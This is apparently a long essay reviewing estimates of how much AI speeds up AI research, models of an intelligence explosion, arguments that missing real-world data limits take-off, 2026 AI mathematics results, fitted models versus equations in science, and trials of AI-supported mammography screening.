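Kwa shows that the estimated rise in output hardly depends on whether more code can make up for less thinking, because the eightfold increase in code already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code were a poor substitute for other work, they would have moved much of their time away from coding, leaving plenty for thinking. To still produce eight times the code, they would have to be coding perhaps 23 times as fast, and output would rise about 2.75-fold. If code were a very good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time on it. Coding about four times as fast would then be enough, and output would rise about 3.1-fold.

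The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early 2025 trial, open-source developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the true increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up important code less than trivial code, and estimates that output per researcher is 1.8 to 2.1 times the old level. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming every dependency in a project and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5.

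Even a researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done won't make AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because many ideas need a computer experiment before anyone knows whether they work. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of AI research = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, 2.5 times the labour makes research about 1.65 times as fast. Doubling the speed takes about 3.5 times the labour. An eightfold increase in code therefore makes research well under twice as fast, even though Kwa is fairly optimistic about each step from code to research.

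Asking researchers is no more reliable. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down by about 20%. The trial involved older tools and less experienced users, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are wrong now. But METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its model at that time was very low, but thought the survey did little to support this conclusion.

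### What doubling the pace must have taken

Cotra does the reverse calculation, asking how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI really is making the company's models improve twice as fast.

The speed-up in research labour has to be more than twofold. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If training power is growing no faster than before, better methods must account for all of the acceleration in AI progress, and Cotra estimates that they must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments isn't growing faster either, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.

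Ideas also get harder to find, and a company that progresses faster uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra thinks that after several months at the higher speed, researchers may need about ten times their unaided labour. Each researcher would then do ten days of thinking, reading and coding in one. Hiring nine more people for each researcher would achieve less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

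Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because people have judged their own speed with AI badly before. Kwa's figure for a doubling was only 3.5. Most of the gap comes from the extra steps in Cotra's calculation, since Kwa's formula measures the speed of research at a single point in time and doesn't separate out the contribution of computing power used for training or the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

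Both sides can cite Cotra's result, which suggests that AI already helps its developers a great deal, but that a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace of progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate of new methods again would take another fourfold increase in labour, and more as ideas get harder to find. Cotra points out that AI help has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, because the human workforce is growing at about its old rate. She expects that it will keep growing, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

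### Experiments as a brake

Sceptics argue mainly that computing power for experiments will limit the speedup. Researchers who think ten times as fast will soon have more ideas than they can test. Under Greenblatt's formula, adding labour without adding chips always speeds up research, but by much less than the increase in labour. Ten times the labour would make research about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour would make it about 13 times as fast.

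A much more pessimistic assumption is that every unit of research needs a fixed amount of experimentation, so extra thinking is useless once all the chips are in use. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of how well computing power can replace research labour range widely, from not at all, as in this case, to fairly easily. The true value could determine whether AI research goes into runaway acceleration.

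There are two main replies. The first is that computing power is growing too. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which by the same formula is enough on its own to raise the speed of research about 1.6-fold. This could support very fast progress, but it depends on companies buying more hardware, so it is a weaker kind of feedback than software improving itself. The second reply is that the limit doesn't seem to be slowing research yet. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

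That finding would be very valuable if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz complains. The finding also covers only a year, and a shortage that doesn't matter when research is twice as fast may matter a lot when it is ten times as fast.

### Two conditions for a runaway

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, asks whether software progress has been fast enough to sustain an explosion with a fixed number of chips and people. The analysis begins with a dispute similar to the one about the copied researcher Ava, over whether enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In the usual growth models, they can, so enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of improvement.

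*Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Making AI more efficient is like adding AI workers. If capability lags behind, these workers are concentrated on the tasks they can do while people struggle with the rest. If efficiency lags behind, AI can do nearly everything, but the same chips have to cover a growing number of tasks, so there are too few AI workers for them all.

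An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough. Each has its own returns ratio, and both ratios have to be above one. (For capability, the ratio counts doublings of the most research that the remaining human tasks would allow if AI labour were unlimited.)

Tadepalli estimates AI capability from METR's measurements of the longest software and research tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take people, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and estimates from METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting returns ratio is 3.45, which is above one, but the plausible range goes down to 0.6.

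The returns ratio for efficiency is much closer to one. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency must grow at least that fast for its ratio to exceed one. The table converts each of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines into a separate ratio.

| Source of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Returns ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
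| Computing power to train language models to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that also work at small scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Only the top row measures the cost of *running* AI, which determines how many AI researchers a company can have, and it comes from a small set of models over a short time. Tadepalli's combined ratio is 1.07, very close to the threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

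Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and neither was fast enough in the remaining 7%. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than any other factor. An explosion never happened in the fifth of the simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fastest fifth.

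Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as roughly even odds of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on how the ranges were chosen and on whether the model is right. The model leaves out experiments, so the need to run them, which is the limit on progress that worries sceptics most, doesn't affect the result. It counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, which makes an explosion look less likely. The method needs a period when people still did nearly all the research, so it can't simply be rerun on the past year, when the feedback was strongest.

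Companies have been publishing the share of work that AI does, which is the measure closest to what Tadepalli calls capability. That share could reach 90% without causing an explosion if the cost of running the models isn't falling fast enough. Outsiders would learn more from regular, independent measurements of how much computing power a company's best models need to do the same work.

### How far to extend the curve

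People who followed AI research closely have recently expected too little from it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's central estimate is far above that. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that progress is about to slow down, but it doesn't justify every extrapolation.

The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is similar to the work already automated. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though they saw "signs of life". If those parts are the last to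 be automated, progress could slow when only the most important work is left.

At the start of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his forecast partly because of METR's assessment and partly because of how quickly AI has solved open problems in mathematics.

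One objection is that AI has been better at proving things than at asking deep questions or opening new fields, as Ord has argued. Patel answers that AI companies need deep questions less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians solve problems in order to understand their subject, while an AI company wants a training method that works, even if nobody can explain why. Persistently trying combinations of known ideas could therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Patel adds that researchers had most of the ingredients of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, before anyone combined them in 2017.

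This is a strong reply to the claim that AI research needs a kind of genius that machines lack. It is a weaker reply to the objection that experiments slow research down. A computer can easily check a finished proof, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. But a new training method may look excellent in a small test and fail in a large model, and finding that out can take weeks on expensive chips.

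## Why missing data could prevent a sudden take-off

Researchers can test a new training method on a computer, though the test can take weeks. Finding out whether a drug works or a restaurant makes money requires patients or diners, and extra computing power can't supply them. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that, because of this difference, AI systems could take over AI research completely without soon becoming superhuman at much else.

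The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an AI system that improves itself inside a data centre to get ever better scores on its tests and then do badly outside. His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody, human or machine, gets good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most tasks.
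3. Learning more from each example doesn't help, because for most tasks the examples don't exist.
4. Simulations and artificial data can't replace them.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed's argument is about timing. He thinks superintelligence is possible, and he doubts that the world will look remotely normal in fifty years. But if he is right, AI can't become superhuman outside programming until businesses adopt it, and how soon that happens depends on people changing their habits, much as Hosu expected.

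### Practice and transfer

To support the first step, Reed points to how uneven AI abilities are. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose consistently at noughts and crosses. Developers now improve their models largely with practice environments, in which a model attempts a task and gets a reward if it succeeds. Mechanize, a company that makes these environments, says each one takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. This suggests that skill does not carry over easily from one task to another.

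A reader of the essay replied that skill might suddenly start to carry over to new tasks. In grokking, a neural network that has only memorised its training examples begins, after much more training, to get new examples right. The reader admitted that nobody knows where the threshold for this would be. Grokking is also weak evidence here because it involves new examples of a task the network has already practised, while Reed is asking about tasks it has never tried.

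Human beings are a better counterexample. The human brain evolved to solve problems like finding food and getting along in small groups, yet people learn to fly aircraft and negotiate bond sales. They do have to practise, which is consistent with the first step, but a few years are usually enough. An AI system that learned as quickly as a person, and shared what it learned with all its copies, could be deployed knowing little about a job and soon become good at it.

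Reed answers this objection by saying that AI researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on, which evolution had and a data centre lacks. Asking for varied problems is reasonable, but a data centre has plenty of problems. Researchers could test how fast a system learns an unfamiliar game, a new programming language or an area of science that they had kept out of its training data. These problems may not be varied enough, but the human case suggests that the problems that shape a learner don't have to resemble the ones it eventually solves.

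### Data that nobody recorded

To show how much AI's programming ability depends on existing data, Reed asks how good it would be if the internet had never existed. He guesses that catching up would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Even ten billion hours is five million years of full-time work. He thinks most tasks today are where programming would be without the internet.

Programming is unusual because the written record is the work itself. For most jobs, people have written about the work but haven't recorded the steps. Reed compares training on such writing to teaching the chess program AlphaZero from commentary instead of from games against itself. He finds that Claude can write compellingly about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

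The third step is simple arithmetic, because a system that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing from no examples. The argument's weak point is its claim that there are no examples. A new restaurant manager may never have seen a record of anyone running a restaurant, but already knows a lot about customers, wages and spoiled food. A language model's training data covers these subjects too, though the model lacks feedback on its own decisions. Better learning could therefore reduce the practice a system needs, perhaps by a great deal, but probably not to zero.

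Reed has two objections to the idea that an AI system could practise in a simulation. One is that AI researchers in a data centre can't tell from a test alone whether a system has improved at a skill. Even in programming, where feedback is unusually good, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

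The other objection comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Millions of people reveal what they want through their choices, and until they choose, that information doesn't exist for a simulator to copy. Reed's example is the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, but his opponents make it useless by about the fifth minute.

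Simulators work when the rules are known exactly, as in chess. A learned simulator, a model fitted to records of how some system behaved, can cover much more of the world, but it is reliable only in situations similar to those in the records. If an AI system searches hard for a plan that succeeds in the simulator, it will tend to find plans that succeed only because the simulator is wrong, which supports Reed. But a simulator can be useful without replacing real tests. If it correctly rules out nine designs in ten, researchers have only the remaining tenth to build and test.

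The objection from markets, that customers may not know what they want until they see it, also doesn't apply to nature. A protein folds the same way whether or not anyone has measured it, so scientists can get the data they lack by measuring, without selling anything. AI systems might even collect the data themselves, in laboratories where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

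Reed allows for something similar in business. An AI company could build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, though he adds that this would take a lot of time and money. He is surely right about that, but the possibility weakens his fifth step, because AI systems could get the contact with the world they need without being deployed throughout the economy. The speed of a take-off in any field then depends on how quickly that contact produces an answer.

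### Fields where a computer can check the answer

In mathematics, the answer can come within a day. Patel recalls that two years ago, AI could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal systems had solved a Millennium Prize problem by proving that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. Patel says this took 88 hours. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

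Hundreds more results followed on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of these 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues put at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples to existing conjectures.

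Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Experimental scientists rarely find out about their mistakes so soon. The work also took little computing power. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used as much as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, all 372 results would take about 1,100 hours, or less than seven weeks on a single subscription running day and night.

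OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes three more discoveries that came on 26 October. One disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size. Another concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons.

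In November, OpenAI solved what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). One was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that the number of edges needed to get from any corner of a many-sided shape in high dimensions to any other is at most a fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI disproved it, as the mathematician Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

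On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

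The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), without having to read all 17 million lines or learn anything new about the physical world. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement the experts had vetted, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

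Parts of theoretical physics are similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. Graders first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions. The one problem it missed, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

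Astra still solved 46 of the problems without web access. Chandra and colleagues think leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This fits Reed's account quite well, because physics papers contain the calculations themselves. Contributors often made a problem by changing the details of one they had recently published, so the model had to apply a known method to a fairly similar problem.

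The jump of 2026 therefore doesn't refute Reed, who had already made an exception for tasks that consist of text. But his main example was programming, and the exception has turned out to be much larger, now including some of the hardest intellectual work people do.

AI agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics, according to Chandra and colleagues, who call their own problems "turn-the-crank" research. Physicists have to build a theory and find a good question before they have anything to calculate, and a proof checker can't grade the judgement this takes. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents asked to suggest new problems concentrate on details that a person might find uninteresting, and they are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting.

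The recent mathematical results have also had little effect outside mathematics so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Understanding the results could become the slow part of the research, unless people leave that to AI as well, a possibility Aaronson raises without enthusiasm.

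### Fields where the answer takes years

On 9 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement about fluid motion, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last large test before a company applies for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so it would come in late 2029 at the earliest.

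In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. Whether it could do that in an experimental field depends on how much of the work is thinking.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which people spend four thinking and six running experiments. If AI makes the thinking s times as fast, and the experiments take 1/m of the time they used to, then

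speed-up = 1 / (0.4/s + 0.6/m)

The table assumes that the experiments are six one-year studies, which researchers normally run one after another.

| What changes | Thinking (years) | Experiments (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Thinking is ten times as fast | 0.4 | 6 | 1.56 |
| Thinking is instant | 0 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Thinking is instant and half the studies are unnecessary | 0 | 3 | 3.33 |
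| Thinking is instant and all six studies run at once | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Going from thinking ten times as fast to instant thinking saves less than five months. Any further savings have to come from changing the experiments. Cleverer researchers might see that some studies are pointless, or combine two into one. They could also run studies side by side, as long as no study depends on the result of another. But if each study takes a year, the project can't take less than a year.

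A century of progress in five years would require research to be 20 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the experiments in this example would have to take six months in total instead of six years. Running more studies at once can't achieve that, so the studies themselves would have to get shorter.

Drug trials are hard to shorten because they already treat many patients in parallel. Adding patients makes the result more certain, but it can't show in a month what a drug does in a year. Doctors can sometimes use an early sign, such as a change in the blood, to predict how patients will do later. Researchers first need long trials to show that the sign predicts the outcome, but later trials could then be quicker.

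With enough money and patients, a company could also test a hundred promising drugs at the same time. Patients would get many more new drugs each year, though the wait for each one would be the same. Testing in parallel would do less to speed up a feedback loop, because researchers need the result of one generation before they can start the next, and each generation would still take years.

### Which kind of field AI research is

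AI research is much closer to mathematics than to medicine because its experiments run on computers and finish in hours or weeks, and a company with enough chips can run many at once. Patel treats the results in mathematics as a preview of what will happen in AI research. Reed would accept much of this. He agrees that AI may automate AI research, and he notes that a company like Anthropic has an advantage in programming because it is its own customer.

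In May, Reed said that Patel held a version of his view, because Patel had written about an intelligence explosion that depends on broad deployment. But in November, Patel forecast that AI would reach expert skill in every field soon after AI research is automated. The two now disagree about what happens in fields other than AI research.

They can disagree because AI research has two kinds of goal. One is to reach the same test score with, say, half the computing power, and a computer can check whether a new method does that. The other is to build a model that is better at work such as negotiating or running a hospital, which developers can test inside a data centre only with poor substitutes for the job. Progress toward the first goal could be very fast on its own, and it would make AI cheaper and better at whatever developers can measure. It would also produce good negotiators only if those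 gains carry over to work that is hard to measure, and the mathematical results of 2026 provide very little evidence about that.

Reed's argument is therefore quite strong against one scenario, in which an isolated data centre suddenly produces an AI system that is superhuman at everything, but weak against a take-off in AI research itself or in any other field where results are easy to check. It also gets weaker with time. The reader who brought up grokking suggested that companies would start with the industries where deployment is easiest and train their models on feedback from managers. Since a lesson learned from one customer can reach every copy of a model in its next update, the delay might be a few years rather than decades.

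If AI progress is limited by a shortage of data from real work, the people who hold that data have more power than they realise. Reed thinks Europe's long history of science and industry may put it in a better position than its AI companies suggest. He also expects AI companies to consider taking over whole industries one at a time, because owning a business is one way to get its records.

The best evidence about transfer would come from comparing how fast models improve at tasks a computer can grade and at tasks it can't. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled covers only tasks a computer can grade.

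## Models fitted to data in place of equations

Much of science consists of predicting some numbers from others, and Hosu thinks programs fitted to data do this better than equations people write by hand. That is his main reason for expecting machine learning to change research. In an earlier post, *If Van der Waals was a neural network*, he works through the idea using the behaviour of gases as an example.

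### One mole of carbon dioxide

The ideal gas law gives the pressure P of a gas from its volume V, its temperature T and the amount of gas n, counted in moles (one mole is about 6 × 10^23 molecules):

P = nRT/V

R is the same for every gas, about 0.0821 when V is in litres, T in kelvins and P in atmospheres. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 300 K, or 27 °C, the law gives 24.6 atmospheres, but the real pressure is just under 22.

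The error arises because the law treats molecules as points that ignore one another. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected it in 1873 with two extra constants for each gas:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − a·n²/V²

The constant b accounts for the space the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and a accounts for the attraction between them, which lowers it. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 and a about 3.59. The first term comes to 25.7 and the second to 3.6, so the equation gives 22.1 atmospheres.

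Hosu supposes that Van der Waals had fed his measurements to a neural network instead, and had got back a function W:

W(V, T, n, gas) → P

To build W, someone would measure the pressure of several gases at many volumes, temperatures and amounts, and put each reading in a row of a table. The name of a gas isn't a number, so each gas gets its own column, with a 1 in the rows about that gas and a 0 elsewhere. Fitting then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until its errors on these rows are small. R, a and b don't appear in the network, and whatever takes their place is spread across the weights.

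A network with enough weights can match every row it was fitted to and still be useless on new ones. Researchers therefore keep some rows back, perhaps a fifth, and measure the error on those. But if the table has readings at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 litres, a network fitted to the first and last will easily get the middle one right. To test whether it has learned anything more general, researchers have to hold back a whole range of volumes or temperatures.

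Suppose all the readings are for one mole in containers of one to ten litres, at 280 to 400 K, and somebody asks about a container of a tenth of a litre. One common kind of network builds its curve out of straight pieces, so it tends to continue in a straight line outside its data. Near one litre, the pressure rises at a rate of about 19 atmospheres for each litre the volume falls, and continuing that line gives the figure in the third row.

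| Pressure of one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K | 1 litre | 0.1 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 24.6 | 246 |
| Van der Waals, usual constants | 22.1 | 70 |
| Network continuing in a straight line | about 22 | about 39 |
| Real gas | just under 22 | 66 |

At a tenth of a litre, some of the carbon dioxide has turned to liquid, which the network has never seen happen.

The right-hand column makes the Van der Waals equation look better than it should, however, because people usually calculate a and b from the behaviour of carbon dioxide near 304 K and 73 atmospheres, which is very close to the case in question. If they fitted the two constants to the same readings as the network, b would be roughly 0.12. The molecules would then need more room than the container has, and the equation would give a negative pressure. So an equation is safer than a network outside the range of its data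 only if its form is still correct there.

The equation does have an advantage with a new gas, because it needs only two constants, which two suitable measurements can supply. W needs a new set of readings, because it can't predict how a gas behaves from an unfamiliar name. The equation also shows plainly that doubling both the volume and the amount of gas leaves the pressure unchanged, whereas W has to learn this from data.

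### Prediction and understanding

Hosu himself raises the main objection, which is that replacing equations with networks might improve predictions now but slow science later, because a person can look at the Van der Waals equation, see how to improve it, and work out from its odd results which measurements to make next.

The history of the equation supports this. The equation implies that all gases behave alike if their pressures, volumes and temperatures are expressed as multiples of the values at the critical point, the temperature and pressure beyond which liquid and gas are no longer distinct. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used this rule in Leiden to estimate how cold helium had to be to liquefy, and in 1908 he liquefied it. Nobody had made liquid helium before then, so nobody could have fitted W to it.

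Scientists can also combine equations. For example, they can use Van der Waals's equation with the laws of thermodynamics to calculate the work needed to compress a gas, or how much the gas cools as it expands. This advantage is smaller than it used to be, since a computer can do the same calculations numerically with W. But a chemist can't get an idea like "molecules take up space" from W, and that idea also applies to liquids and to the pores in a filter.

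Hosu concedes that people can often improve an equation by looking at it, but he attributes much of their advantage over machines to the way science works. In his account, scientists collect data, build a model, call the model a fact and forget the data. The model then reflects several layers of human categories, which people who know how their colleagues came up with them will naturally handle better than a neural network can. He also thinks machines are held to an unfair standard. To count as better than a string theorist, a machine would have to understand string theory and then explain an experiment that the theory couldn't, which treats the human theory as the only possible starting point.

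His complaint about lost data is reasonable, but it is no answer to the helium example, in which the data had never existed. The complaint is much stronger for problems that have no short equation. Nobody has written down a formula for whether a shadow on an X-ray is cancer or what shape a protein takes, so a scientist who uses a more accurate fitted model for either problem gives up very little understanding.

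One of Hosu's readers thought he was arguing that people can't improve machine-learning models by studying them, and pointed out that people tune most of the successful ones. That is true, but it concerns a different kind of understanding, since an engineer can learn a lot about why a network trains badly without learning anything about gases.

### Letting a program look for the equation

Hosu also claimed that machine learning beats decades of human work on almost every task with numerical inputs and outputs. An equation for carbon dioxide that Roland Span and Wolfgang Wagner published in 1996 is a difficult case for this claim, because it gives the density to within about 0.05% over much of the range that engineers need. Its 42 terms make it inelegant, but no neural network was involved. A program picked the terms from a much larger bank of candidates, according to how well they fitted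 the measurements.

Symbolic regression goes further in this direction by letting a program search for the form of the whole equation. The user supplies the data and some building blocks, such as V, T, unknown constants and the four operations of arithmetic. The program then repeats a few steps:

1. It puts together a large number of random formulas.
2. It fits the constants in each formula to the data.
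3. It scores each formula on its errors, with a penalty for length.
4. It keeps the best formulas, changes parts of them or swaps parts between them, and scores the results.

The penalty matters because a long enough formula can fit any table, including the mistakes in it. These programs usually return a list of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and a person chooses one. For the gas readings, the ideal gas law would be near the short end.

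The difficulty is the number of possible formulas. For one mole of gas, the ideal law has the form c × T ÷ V, which applies two operations to three items. A formula of that size can be filled in 864 ways using V, T, a constant and the four operations. Van der Waals's equation needs six operations, which allows about 1.2 billion. Many of these are the same formula in a different order, but the total still grows too fast for a program to try them all.

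Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark made the search more manageable in *AI Feynman* (2020) by combining it with a neural network. Their program first fits a network to the data, then examines the network for regularities. For example, if the output stays the same when two inputs double together, only their ratio matters, so the program can replace the two inputs with that ratio. The method recovered all 100 equations they tested from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier software they could get recovered 71.

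This is an impressive result on an easy version of the problem, because the data came from the equations themselves and a short correct answer always existed. With real measurements, many different formulas may fit about equally well, and the one selected may have no physical meaning. A scientist can at least read the formula and reject it. So symbolic regression makes a fitted model easier to inspect, but someone still has to explain why the formula works. Symbolic regression is also of little use when the input is a picture with millions of pixels.

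### Testing AI on mammograms

As one example of science neglecting machine learning, Hosu complained that no hospital near him was running a trial of software that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. He cited a review of medical imaging in which software found 88.6% of cases of disease, compared with 79.4% for health professionals. The software also correctly cleared 93.9% of healthy people, compared with 88.1% for the professionals. Hosu noted that the two had not always looked at the same images, so the software could have done better partly because its cases were easier.

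Hosu thought the shortage of data was absurd. Americans have about 37 million mammograms a year. If a fifth of them led to useful follow-up, five years would produce 37 million images linked to what happened to the patient. The largest collection he could find had 1.2 million and was private. Readers replied that people don't want their medical records made public, and that software fitted to radiologists' opinions can't become better than radiologists however many images it gets. The privacy objection is serious. The second objection doesn't apply to Hosu's proposal, which was to fit the software to later diagnoses.

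When he wrote his 2021 post about boring machine learning, a trial called MASAI had been recruiting women in Sweden for six months. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every image, as is usual. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each image a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

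The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. These cancers tend to be aggressive. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The margin of error runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The investigators had decided beforehand to call AI-supported reading no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more, which they narrowly did.

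Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the results as "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) with AI and 93 without, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The evidence for other benefits is stronger. With AI, radiologists had 44% less reading and detected 29% more cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The rate of false alarms was the same in both groups.

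If the 82 interval cancers in the AI group are the 19.5% of cancers that screening missed, screening with AI caught about 338. The same calculation gives about 262 for the control group. AI therefore led to about 76 more detections but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra tumours would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may help some of the women, but others may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them, and a two-year follow-up can't distinguish the two groups.

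Hosu was right that hospitals should test this software, and the results justify much of his enthusiasm. But a radiologist read every image in MASAI, and the software mostly replaced the second reading, so the trial wasn't the comparison between machine and doctor that Hosu wanted. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using the software.

England is running its own trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening before deciding whether to adopt it. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial, called EDITH, will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. It will cover 30 screening sites (张, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*), and at least one radiologist will still read every image. The health service will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the present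 one. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

A more radical arrangement would leave most images without any human reader. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme. If software had read them all first and passed only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, radiologists would have had about 70% less to read, but 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found would have been missed. The researchers ran the software on old images after radiologists had made their decisions, so the study can't show how doctors would behave if they saw only the suspicious cases. Finding that out would require another trial like MASAI, which took nearly five years from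 its first patient to its main result.

### Decision trees lose their lead on tables

Mammography software supports Hosu's 2021 view that specialised predictors matter more than systems that write or talk. His favourite example, the boosted decision tree, has done less well.

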